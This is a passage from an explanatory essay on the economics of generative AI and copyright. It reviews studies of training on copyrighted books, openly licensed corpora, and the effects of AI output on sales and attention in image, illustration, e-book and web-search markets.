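Film studios have more to lose. In August 2025 Netflix published guidance for the companies that make its programmes, with five conditions for using generative AI, which are listed in Kidscreen's *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production* (2025). The output must not substantially recreate copyrighted material, and the tools must not store production data or train on it. Producers should use a secure business version of the tools where possible. Generated material should be temporary and stay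 out of the "final deliverables", the finished material that Netflix receives. Producers may not use AI to replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

According to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, a producer who meets all five conditions may only need to tell Netflix about the plan, but one who fails any of them, or is unsure, has to ask for guidance and may need written approval. Netflix does allow generated material on screen. A month earlier, it had announced its first use of generative AI for visual effects in a series, *The Eternaut*, the trade outlet IBC reported.

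One would expect the fourth condition from a studio worried about ownership, since the studio loses no rights if a director plans a scene with a generated sketch that never appears on screen. But the other conditions concern infringement, confidentiality and performers' consent, and any of these would also be a reason to keep generated material out of a finished film. The guidance is therefore better evidence of Netflix's general caution about generated material than of how much it values copyright.

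### Selling human involvement

In an August 2023 press release, Fiverr (2023), a marketplace for freelance services, announced that its chief executive, Micha Kaufman, supported that year's ruling. Kaufman told clients that they would get "authentic copyrightable services because you're always dealing with humans". That promises too much, because a freelancer can still type one prompt and deliver a picture without copyright. But the statement shows that Fiverr expected clients to care about ownership and saw it as a reason to hire its freelancers.

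Fiverr's later guide for sellers, *Ethics of AI Art*, is more careful and recommends significant human input in every final piece until the law is clearer. Giorgos P., an AI artist quoted in the guide, always reworks generated images in Photoshop before delivering them, but gives the client's needs as the reason. Editing can both improve a picture and create some copyright. If editing restored full ownership, a freelancer who had lost 32 dollars on a 100-dollar project could justify spending up to 32 dollars' worth of time on it. But the copyright covers only what the freelancer adds or changes, so editing is worth less than that to a client who wants to own the whole picture.

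Hiding the use of AI takes less work than editing. Brookings' *AI and the visual arts* points out that even the Copyright Office has no way to tell generated elements from human ones. The 32% fall applies to projects that buyers or researchers could identify as AI art, so a freelancer who hides the use of AI may avoid it but risks a later dispute with the client.

Buyers have started to guard against undisclosed AI use. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) examines the "AI duidu", a kind of wager that Chinese communities for commissioned digital art use to settle suspicions that an artist used AI. Some Chinese courts have granted copyright in AI pictures, so these buyers probably object to AI for reasons beyond ownership.

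### Freelancers who disclose AI use

Clients also pay less to artists who say they use AI, and this discount is easy to confuse with the one caused by the lack of copyright. *The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure* (Hwang and Yang, 2025) uses data collected throughout 2024 on 6,192 creators on Behance, a portfolio site for creative workers, and on 957 creators and 2,000 non-creative freelancers on Upwork. Hwang and Yang counted people as AI users if their service descriptions or tags mentioned AI tools. Creators who declared AI use earned less per project and per hour than those who did not. They also had fewer followers, but the gap in project prices remained after controlling for follower numbers.

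The pattern was reversed among non-creative freelancers, where those who advertised AI skills earned more per project and per hour. Clients may see AI as a sign of competence in non-creative work, but of less effort or originality in art.

Artists who mention AI may be less experienced or do simpler work, so the data do not show that disclosure itself lowers an artist's pay. The 1.54% of creators who offered services both with and without AI allow a fairer comparison, because the same person sets both prices. Hwang and Yang found no significant difference between those prices, so the overall gap could come from differences between the artists who disclose and those who don't. But the group is small, perhaps 110 people, and the standard error is larger than the estimated difference, so the comparison could have missed a real discount.

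Hwang and Yang's data begin after the 2023 ruling, so they cannot separate the effect of clients' distrust of AI from the effect of the missing copyright. The lower rates of 2024 may already include a discount for the lack of ownership, so the disclosure gap should not be added to the 32% fall.

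## Experiments: what copyrighted works add to a model

Freelance prices show that buyers still pay for generated output that nobody owns. But this gives developers a reason to train on protected works only if those works improve the output more than free material would. Yang and Zhang assume that good human works improve an AI model. Experiments can test that assumption, and the results depend a good deal on what the model is for.

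### Fine-tuning on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each writer received $75 for an excerpt of up to 450 words imitating one of 50 prize-winning authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. The writers worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the passage should contain.

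In the first part of the experiment, three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same instructions and samples. In the second part, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's books separately. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, specialised collection. The researchers cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe each one's content, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They excluded from the training data the original passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

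The 28 writers then acted as judges, along with 516 college-educated readers recruited online. No writer judged their own work. Each judge saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and chose either the better written one or the one closer to the author's style. The judges made 10,920 choices.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If judges choose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, the odds for it are 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.85, and the odds for the human excerpt are 0.26 / 0.74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. A ratio of 1 means the judges had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human excerpt. A ratio of 8 means they chose the AI excerpt a little under three times as often as the human one, not eight times as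 often.

| Judges | Question | Odds ratio, prompting | AI chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuning | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The percentages for prompting are calculated from the odds ratios in the same way. Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference on both questions. General readers already leaned towards the AI excerpts on quality before fine-tuning, so training on the author's books added only about 13 percentage points. The gain in likeness to the author was much larger.

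*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports majority votes instead of single choices. Trained writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs when the AI model was only prompted, but in 37.8% after fine-tuning. The numbers of pairs, 150 and 90, match those of Chakrabarty and colleagues, so this may be a second analysis of the same excerpts rather than independent confirmation.

Fine-tuning also made the AI text hard to detect. Pangram, a detection program, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning would therefore make it easier for sellers to hide their use of AI. The prompted text also contained more clichés, which partly explains why the trained writers disliked it.

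The median cost of fine-tuning on one author and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, was 81 dollars. The trained writers would have charged 25,000 dollars. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not count the work of turning the raw text into a coherent book. If editing cost 5,000 dollars, the book would still recover its cost after about 1,270 sales at 4 dollars a copy, while the novelist in the earlier example would need 20,000 sales.

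The experiment did not compare copyrighted books with public-domain ones. For imitating an author's style, the author's own books have no public-domain substitute, since a model can't learn Han Kang's style from Jane Austen's novels. It is less clear whether improving quality requires copyrighted books, because fine-tuning on good public-domain novels might also have removed the clichés. GPT-4o had also been trained on large amounts of copyrighted text before the experiment, so the prompting results don't measure how well a model writes without such text.

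These choices are weak evidence about sales. The judges compared an AI imitation of an author with another person's imitation, not with the author's own book. They read a page or two and paid nothing, whereas a novel has to keep a reader interested for 300 pages, and many people buy it because of who wrote it. Some buyers might avoid a book they knew was AI-generated, while others might accept it at a lower price. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and only data on actual sales can show how buyers respond.

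### What models recall from pirated books

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, studied commercial models as people use them. They measured how much better a model recalls a book if it is in Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that Shawn Presser assembled for training language models. For each of 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, they took up to 100 short passages, hid a name in each and asked the model to supply it. They did not tell the model which book a passage came from.

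Comparing a model's scores on books inside and outside Books3 would mislead, because the pirates may have favoured popular books, which a model can also learn about from reviews and summaries. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes a book's chance of being in Books3 but should not otherwise affect the score. The pirate library behind Books3 had especially many books from certain years, and almost 14% of the collection dates from 2013 and 2014. Suppose books from one year are 40 percentage points more likely to be in Books3 than books from another, and a model scores 1.1 points higher on them. If Books3 is the only reason for the difference, being in it raises a book's score by 1.1 / 0.4, or about 2.8 points.

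That is close to the actual estimate for GPT-3.5, which is 2.8 more correct names per 100 passages. Since the average score was about 12, this is an improvement of 23%. The improvement was 21% for GPT-4o and between 7% and 9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model. A smaller Llama model showed no effect.

The method fails if publication year affects the scores for another reason. A book from 2022 has had less time than one from 2014 to attract reviews and quotations, and it may have appeared too late for some models' training. Jia and Nagaraj controlled for the number of reviews and ratings, which barely changed the estimates but does not fully solve the timing problem. They also found that being in Books3 lowered the score for the most popular books, a result they call puzzling.

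The effect was largest for little-known books, probably because a model can learn the names in a famous novel from many other texts, while an obscure novel may have no substitute.

In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, published in September 2025, the law professor Matthew Sag objects that the test measures memorisation and reveals "almost nothing" about a model's general performance. Filling in a hidden name is nearly the same task as predicting the next word, which models are trained to do. The test does little to show whether a model can summarise a report or follow instructions. Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that the test is narrow but present it as a measure of performance, and Sag is right that the 23% should not be read as a 23% better product.

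A test of names is even weaker evidence about sales. A model that can name the boy on the branch in *The Lightning Thief* does not replace the novel. A model's detailed knowledge might replace a manual or a travel guide, and most of the books with a listed genre are nonfiction, but Jia and Nagaraj did not measure whether this happens.

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, looked for signs that OpenAI had trained on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, which co-author Tim O'Reilly founded. GPT-4o scored 82% on paywalled text. Roughly, this means that 82% of the time, it would show stronger recognition of a passage it could have trained on than of one it could not have. Guessing would give 50%. The smaller GPT-4o Mini showed no such recognition. The result suggests that OpenAI trained on the books, but it doesn't measure how much they improved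 the model.

### Training with and without protected works

A more direct test is to train similar models with and without protected works. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) did this for Norwegian in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. Adding books and newspapers controlled by publishers tended to improve the models on a variety of tasks, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse. Novels can therefore be very useful for training a model to imitate a novelist, even if they don't improve its other work or make it worse.

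According to Helsedirektoratet's *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material*, the Norwegian government commissioned the research to inform possible agreements with rights holders. The National Library has since reached an agreement with Kopinor, which represents authors and publishers.

*Stacked from One* (2026) reports a similar comparison for Books3. Models trained without it had worse perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word. The paper suggests that professional authors' prose is well organised and has less noise than text from other sources. But the comparison did not replace Books3 with an equal amount of good public-domain prose, which a developer could use for free.

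### Models trained on open text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tried to find out how good a model can be without unlicensed text. They collected eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, including research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, textbooks and old books. Many of these works are still under copyright, but developers can use them for free because the owners have already given permission.

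The researchers trained two models called Comma on this text. Both have 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The table gives average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Tokens are words or parts of words.

| Model | Training text | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | Open | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | Unlicensed | 1 trillion | 54.5 |
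| Llama 1 | Unlicensed | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | Open | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | Unlicensed | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | Unlicensed | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unlicensed | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

The open models did about as well as others with the same amount of training, including Llama 1, which Meta trained partly on Books3. They were especially good at programming. A smaller experiment compared models that differed only in their training text. The model trained on the open text scored 40.8 on average, compared with 39.6 for the Pile, an older collection that includes Books3, and 43.7 for FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of web pages.

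Comma's clearest weakness was on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. Comma v0.1-1T scored 62.6, while the models with similar training scored between 70 and 78. The open collection contains few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports, which seem to matter most for this test. If so, the protected works that Comma lacked here were written more by bloggers and hobbyists than by novelists.

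None of the 11 tests measures whether anyone would want to read Comma v0.1-1T's prose. Less than 2% of the model's training text came from Project Gutenberg and the main collection of books published before 1929. The model probably couldn't write a convincing contemporary novel, but the tests didn't measure this.

Open text is also in short supply. The filtered collection came to about 460 billion tokens, so the researchers repeated many sources six times to train on 1 trillion tokens, and some up to 16 times to train on 2 trillion. Qwen3's training used almost 80 times as many tokens as the filtered collection contains. Its much higher score may come more from the amount of training than from the use of protected works, and Kandpal and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as fair. But a developer who wants that much human text cannot get it from open sources alone.

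The shortage is worse in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest collection of openly licensed German text, which has about 155 billion tokens. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch collection that follows a stricter rule than Kandpal and colleagues did. It leaves out works under share-alike licences, which require adaptations to carry the same licence, because a model might count as an adaptation of its training text.

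For images, Kandpal and colleagues mention CommonCanvas, a collection of about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences for training image generators. LAION-5B, the source of training images for Stable Diffusion, has billions. The size of a collection alone doesn't determine how good a model's pictures are, but the difference suggests that openly licensed pictures of any particular subject or style may be hard to find.

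### Synthetic data

Developers can enlarge a small collection with synthetic data, material that an AI model generates for training other models. Kandpal and colleagues excluded it because the law has not settled whether anyone can put an open licence on text from a model trained on unlicensed works. That question remains open even though the lack of copyright in AI output seems to make synthetic data an ideal free alternative.

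Contracts can also restrict training on AI output, even when no copyright protects it. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the Japanese project LLM-jp builds training data only with models under suitable open-source licences. It rules out OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama because their terms forbid training competing models on their output or limit what a developer may release. It also rejects other people's datasets made with these models, even when the datasets have permissive licences. A developer who never agreed to such terms may not be bound by them, so LLM-jp may be more cautious than the law requires.

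Synthetic data can also depend indirectly on protected works. If a model trained on a novelist's books generates 10,000 stories in the novelist's style, a second model can learn that style from the stories without its developer copying the books.

### One work and the whole collection

Leaving out a single book would probably not change any of these models noticeably, but books collectively could still be valuable to developers. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) offer a way to make this difference precise. They propose that an output should infringe a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. The current legal test is whether the output is substantially similar to the work.

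C is the collection of training works, and g(C) is everything a model could generate after training on C. An output depends on a work c if it belongs to g(C) but not to g(C without c). The same definition applies to a group of works, such as one author's novels or everything under copyright.

Suppose a single number describes each work's style, from 0 for very plain to 10 for very ornate. A model trains on 11 works, one at each whole number, and can generate any style between two works it has trained on, so it covers the whole range from 0 to 10. Removing any one of the nine works from 1 to 9 changes nothing, because the model can still blend the works on either side. Removing only the work at 10 eliminates the styles between 9 and 10, which are a tenth of the range, and removing only the work at 0 eliminates the tenth between 0 and 1. These individual losses add up to only a fifth of the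 range, but removing all 11 works together eliminates the whole range.

A group of works can therefore have a stronger claim than its members. Removing only the work at 9 loses nothing, removing only the work at 10 loses one unit, and removing both loses two. Liang and Lu prove that the outputs that depend on a group include all those that depend on its individual members, and can include more. They suggest that a licence for a group might therefore be worth more than separate licences combined.

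Comma approximates what a model can generate when its developer removes everything without an open licence from the training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues added each author's complete works as a group, and the imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more text. This is consistent with any one novel being replaceable by the author's others. Jia and Nagaraj came closest to measuring the effect of single books, but they measured only how well a model recalled those same books.

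Some single works do matter. Adding a twelfth work at 30, far from all the others, triples the model's range, and two-thirds of the new range depends on that one work. Whether single works still matter this much as collections grow depends on how often creators produce something radically new. Liang and Lu prove that if extreme works are rare enough and new works spread in all directions, the share of possible outputs that depend on any single work shrinks towards zero. If radical breakthroughs keep coming, that share doesn't necessarily shrink towards zero. They suggest that genre fiction may be closer to the first case and literary fiction to the second.

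Their measure counts how much a model could generate, not how good the output is or what anyone would pay for it. Removing a work can leave this measure unchanged even if the work makes the output better or more likely to succeed. Checking the criterion directly would require retraining the model without the work, which is usually far too expensive, though researchers are developing approximations.

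Imitations complicate the criterion further. If someone publishes a generated story at 9.8 and a developer treats it as an independent work, the model loses only 0.2 units instead of a whole one when the developer removes the work at 10, even though the story exists only because of that work. Liang and Lu would count a second model's outputs as depending on the original work if the first model needed that work, even if the second developer trained on synthetic data and used no protected works.

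A developer's incentive to train depends on the value of the whole collection. Suppose 200,000 protected books together add 10 million dollars to a model's earnings. That is 50 dollars a book on average, but dropping any one of them might reduce those earnings by only a few cents. An author who bargains alone can withhold only that small amount, and such small effects also make it hard to base royalties on each work's contribution. The developer would still earn 10 million dollars more by training on all the books.

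## Marketplace data: does AI output take sales and attention from human work?

A developer may earn 10 million dollars more by training on 200,000 books without reducing the authors' sales. For example, someone who uses the model to summarise a report would not have bought a novel instead. Authors lose income when buyers choose generated output over human work, which is called market substitution. Online marketplaces offer evidence of this because they record what people upload, buy and view.

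### How difference-in-differences works

A simple comparison of a market before and after AI arrived would mix the effect of AI with everything else that changed. Difference-in-differences, the method discussed earlier for AI art prices, uses a second market that AI did not reach to estimate what would have happened anyway. Suppose an image website begins to accept AI pictures of tennis balls but still bars AI pictures of famous brands. Artists upload these numbers of human-made pictures a month:

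| Market | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis balls (AI allowed) | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Brands (AI barred) | 100 | 110 | +10 |

Monthly uploads of tennis-ball pictures fell by 10, but judging by the brand market, they would have risen by 10 without AI. The estimated effect of AI is therefore 20 fewer pictures a month, or 18% of the 110 that artists would otherwise have uploaded.

This estimate is right only if the two markets would have grown equally without AI. Researchers usually check whether the markets moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but not proven. AI must also not affect the second market. If photographers switched from tennis balls to brands because of AI and took 5 of the extra brand pictures, brand uploads would have risen by only 5 without AI, and the true effect would be −15.

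Economists often run the comparison on logarithms to get percentage effects. A coefficient b corresponds to a change of 100 × (e^b − 1) percent, so a coefficient of −0.217 means a fall of about 20%.

### An image marketplace that admitted AI

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a marketplace much like the one in this example, one of the largest sellers of stock images, which are ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license. The marketplace announced in December 2022 that it would admit AI images and began admitting them six months later. It did not allow AI images that feature brands or serve as news images, mainly because of copyright concerns.

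Goldberg and Lam collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search keywords and treated each keyword as a separate market. The 395 brand keywords, such as Starbucks and Chanel, are the comparison group. Artists must label AI images, and the site suspends those who lie, so the labels are probably reliable. From the seventh month after the announcement, the effects on the markets open to AI were:

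| Monthly outcome | All images | Human images |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active artists | +89% | −22% |
| Images sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images that sell | −4.8 percentage points | −5.6 percentage points |

The paper's introduction gives the rise in sales as 39%, which is the coefficient of 0.390 before converting it to a percentage change. The converted figures are also approximate, because Goldberg and Lam add 1 to each count before taking the logarithm and the typical market sold only about five new images a month. They can see only whether an image has ever sold, not how often.

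Human artists lost sales while the whole market grew. If a market would have sold 100 new images a month without AI, the estimates imply that it now sells 148, of which 68 are human and 80 AI. Some of the 32 lost human sales may be due to artists uploading fewer pictures. But human sales fell by more than human uploads, so the average new human picture had roughly 15% fewer sales. This suggests that AI images took sales from human ones (market substitution), and also that competition from them reduced human production (crowding out).

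The site charges the same price for every image, so these buyers did not choose AI images to save money. They could also see which images were AI, so they were willing to pay as much for pictures that may have no copyright owner as for copyrighted photographs.

Human uploads fell by 14% and the number of human artists by 16% in the six months between the announcement and the admission of AI images, so competition on the site cannot explain the whole decline in human work. Some artists may have left because they expected to lose sales, and others because they objected to AI.

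The effect on quality was small. Goldberg and Lam trained a program on older images to predict which new ones would sell, and used its predictions to measure quality. The average score for new images rose by 0.45 points from about 49. Human images also improved slightly, from which they infer that the weaker artists left. But sales of human images became concentrated among fewer artists, which suggests that some who left had been selling well. The measure gives higher scores to images that resemble past successes, so it may underrate good images that are unusual.

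AI also gave buyers a more varied selection. Goldberg and Lam represented each image as a list of numbers and measured how widely new images were spread around the typical older image in the same market. The spread grew by about 6% overall but shrank by about 4% among human-made images, so less of the variety came from human artists.

Human uploads fell by 17% in markets where most pictures show people and by 23% in the others. A picture of a recognisable person needs a signed release, which may be easier to get for a photograph of a real model than for an AI image that resembles someone by accident. Human sales fell by 23% in the smaller half of the markets and by 38% in the larger half, although total uploads grew most in small markets and Goldberg and Lam warn that niche markets are especially at risk.

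The brand markets are an imperfect comparison. Before AI arrived, 82% of new images in the brand markets sold, against 24% in the other markets. Subscribers can use only a set number of images a month, so one who downloads an AI picture may have to give up a brand picture, which would hide part of AI's effect. A second analysis that gave more weight to brand markets with dissimilar images produced largely consistent results.

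### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Viewing the art is free, and creators use the attention to sell subscriptions, commissions and printed books. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied what happened there after the American company Anlatan launched NovelAI, an image generator unusually good at this style, on 3 October 2022.

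By November, AI images made up 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics. A comic needs the same character in the same clothes in every panel, and the generator changed such details from one picture to the next. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of these artists switched mainly to AI.

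Over the next six months, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The average illustrator posted 1.56 works a month, so this amounts to about two fewer works a year. The estimate would be too low if AI also discouraged some comic artists, and too high if comics gained viewers who had tired of AI illustrations.

Kim and colleagues estimate that commercial illustrators, most of whose posts link to a site where they sell something, reduced their uploads by 14.3% relative to commercial comic artists. Other illustrators reduced theirs by 9.4% relative to other comic artists. The estimate is larger for commercial illustrators even though their uploads held up about 6% better than other illustrators', because commercial comic artists posted about 12% more relative to other comic artists. The larger estimate therefore depends on whether, without AI, commercial illustrators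 would also have posted more relative to other illustrators.

The most productive 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. Earlier studies of prominent artists found declines of 21% to 38%, so results for a website's best-known creators may not apply to everyone else.

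Attention fell more than uploads did. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they want to keep, and new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, depending on the statistical controls. Bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already begun to diverge in the two months before the launch, and Kim and colleagues attribute the August gap to an unusually large comics fair. Bookmarks don't measure sales either, though a creator who loses viewers has fewer people to sell to.

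Among recent illustrations by established creators, AI ones received an average of 63 bookmarks a month and human ones 75. So many AI pictures are arriving that together they could take a good deal of attention from human artists, even if each gets somewhat less than a human picture.

If AI pictures caused the decline, it should be worse where there are more of them. Most Pixiv art is fan art of existing franchises such as *Pokémon*, so Kim and colleagues compared franchises. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A franchise that had 1,000 illustrations a month and then received 500 AI ones a month scores 0.5. Their estimates imply that such a franchise would have about 45% fewer bookmarks per illustration and 7% fewer uploads than one without AI pictures. The pattern is strong for bookmarks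 but weaker for uploads, where chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong about 7.5% of the time.

The most exposed 15% of illustrators adapted to the competition. They used the descriptive tags popular for AI pictures less often and spread their work over slightly more franchises. A creator can therefore move away from the subjects where AI is most common without the change showing in their total output.

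### More books, mostly with few readers

Human production looks different for books. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) estimates that new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. Amazon said its own data did not show that much growth but would not share the data, according to a press report quoted by FlowingData.

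Reimers and Waldfogel ran previews of about 48,000 books through the AI detector Pangram. They found AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023, but in more than 60% of new books during 2025. If AI alone had raised the number of new books from 100,000 to 300,000 a month, two-thirds of the new total would contain AI text, which is close to the share they detected. The AI books therefore seem to have added to the human ones rather than replaced them.

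Most of the AI books had few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel measured readership by the number of customer ratings, which closely tracks sales. After adjusting for age, they found that AI books had 61% fewer ratings than human books of the same category and month. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

Much of the gap arises because new authors and those with little past success were more likely to use AI. In a smaller sample that followed individual authors, the difference between the same author's books with and without AI was only 35% to 40% of the full gap. An AI book's low readership is therefore a poor measure of how much AI harms a given author's writing.

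Readers wanted some of the additional books. The average new book became less popular, but the 500th most popular new book in a category became more popular because so many more books were released. The top 200 did not become more popular. Releases grew fastest in nonfiction, especially travel, where the monthly number rose about ninefold. Romance and children's books had some of the lowest shares of AI text.

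Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They found that AI books added 0.4% to the surplus from new human-written books in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. In the paper's first version, from January 2026, they used a different calculation and put the possible long-run gain at a quarter to a half.

The result depends on how readily readers substitute one book for another, represented by a number σ between 0 and 1. Each book adds to a sum according to its appeal, and the surplus is roughly proportional to that sum raised to the power 1 − σ. If AI books add 10% to the sum, the surplus rises by about 5.5% at σ = 0.443, the value Reimers and Waldfogel use, but only 2.4% at σ = 0.75. Across the values they tried, the gain for 2025 ranged from 3.2% to 9.8%.

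Readers can gain from AI books even as human authors lose sales. Suppose a reader values a human-written guidebook at $10 and can buy it for $4, a surplus of $6. The same reader values an AI guidebook at only $7 but can buy it for 50 cents, a surplus of $6.50. The reader is 50 cents better off with the AI guidebook, but the human author loses a $4 sale.

Authors who were active before AI began publishing more in 2024, and Reimers and Waldfogel contrast this with the studies of images. In a later revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they add that these authors' output of books without AI content stayed stable, so the increase came from books with AI content. Crowding out could take longer to appear in books than in images, because a stock photographer may upload dozens of pictures a month and can stop at once, while a novelist may take years to finish a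 book already under way. Authors may also keep writing after their income falls.

### Falling income per book

Sales records suggest that income from individual books has fallen in at least one part of the market. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 genre-fiction e-books, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. Three of the researchers also worked on the fine-tuning experiment. The team ran the full text of each book through Pangram and matched the results to daily Amazon sales. None of the books had a notice telling readers whether they contained AI text.

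| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with more than 25% AI text sold, on average, about half as many copies as books with none. But these AI books' share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 in the year after its release, before Amazon's commission. It sold 80,431 copies, even though US copyright would cover only the human part of such a book.

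About 19 times as many books in the sample sold at least one copy a quarter in early 2026 as in early 2023, but together they earned only about nine times as much, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. That drop exaggerates the effect of AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so all of them were new at the start and many were past their best sales by 2026.

A fairer comparison covers only each book's advance orders and first 90 days on sale. By this measure, revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres. Among books without AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the decline is not just the result of adding many poor sellers to the average. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard it as a sign of market dilution, in which a large volume of AI output reduces the sales of human works without copying their protected expression.

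The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. AI books appeared latest in that group and were least common there, so Chakrabarty and colleagues think a general market decline is unlikely to explain the losses elsewhere. But one group of genres is weak evidence for that conclusion, since fantasy may have become more popular. Human books held about 88% of the top 25 places in the study's sample when a genre had the least AI, but 63% when it had the most. Some of that difference is inevitable, because AI books can't take top places in a genre that has hardly any.

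These results can fit with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that the readership of human books stayed roughly constant. They looked at ratings for all kinds of e-books, while Chakrabarty and colleagues looked at revenue from one kind of fiction. An author may also publish as many books as before and earn less from each. Neither study has a comparison group as good as Pixiv's comic artists, so the evidence that AI caused any loss is weaker for authors than for illustrators.

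Chakrabarty and colleagues expect similar effects in music, where a song costs little to release and many songs compete for the same listeners, but they have no data on it. Testing the prediction would require AI's share of plays as well as its share of uploaded tracks, because AI made up 20% of the books in their sample but only about 12% of the sales.

### AI summaries in web search

Generated output can also replace a visit to a website. Google's AI Overviews are short generated answers on the search page, often placed above the links to the websites that supplied the information. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect of these answers with a field experiment that randomly assigned people to groups. With enough participants, the groups should differ only in what the researchers change, so the researchers don't need to assume that two markets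 would have moved together.

More than 1,000 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in early 2026. For some of them, the extension also hid the AI-generated overviews. The researchers report on ProMarket that an overview reduced clicks through to websites in the ordinary search results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%.

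Google can profit from the overviews without owning the copyright in them. It earns money from advertising, and the trade publication PPC Land reports that clicks on sponsored results did not change. Copyright might not help the websites much, because an overview can repeat the facts on a page without copying its wording.

PPC Land also reports that the overviews did not improve people's experience of search. If so, the websites lost visitors without the gain to consumers that Reimers and Waldfogel found in books. But two weeks is too short to show whether websites with fewer visitors will publish less, which could eventually make search worse.

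### Separating AI's arrival from training on protected works

These studies measure the total effect of AI's arrival and don't isolate the effect of training on protected works. Suppose human artists would sell 100 pictures a month without AI, 80 if they competed with a generator trained only on free and licensed pictures, and 68 if the generator had also trained on protected ones. A study of AI's arrival would measure a loss of 32 sales, but only 12 of those would be due to training on protected pictures, and the other 20 would be lost anyway. The marketplace studies have figures for sales without AI and for sales alongside generators trained on protected pictures, but none for sales alongside a generator trained only on free and licensed ones.

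The differences between franchises on Pixiv are slightly better evidence of the effect of training material. Kim and colleagues think AI pictures were more common in some franchises partly because more and better training material was available for them. But they also mention differences in how strictly owners enforce their copyright and in whether someone had built a specialised model, and the comparison cannot separate these from the effect of training material.

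Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five other books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the internet. These phrases made up 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, compared with 37.7% in the top 50 books without AI text. Among the AI bestsellers, those with more of these phrases also earned more. This is consistent with models having learned from books that are hard to replace with web pages, but the findings do not show that a model copied any particular book or that the phrases caused the sales.

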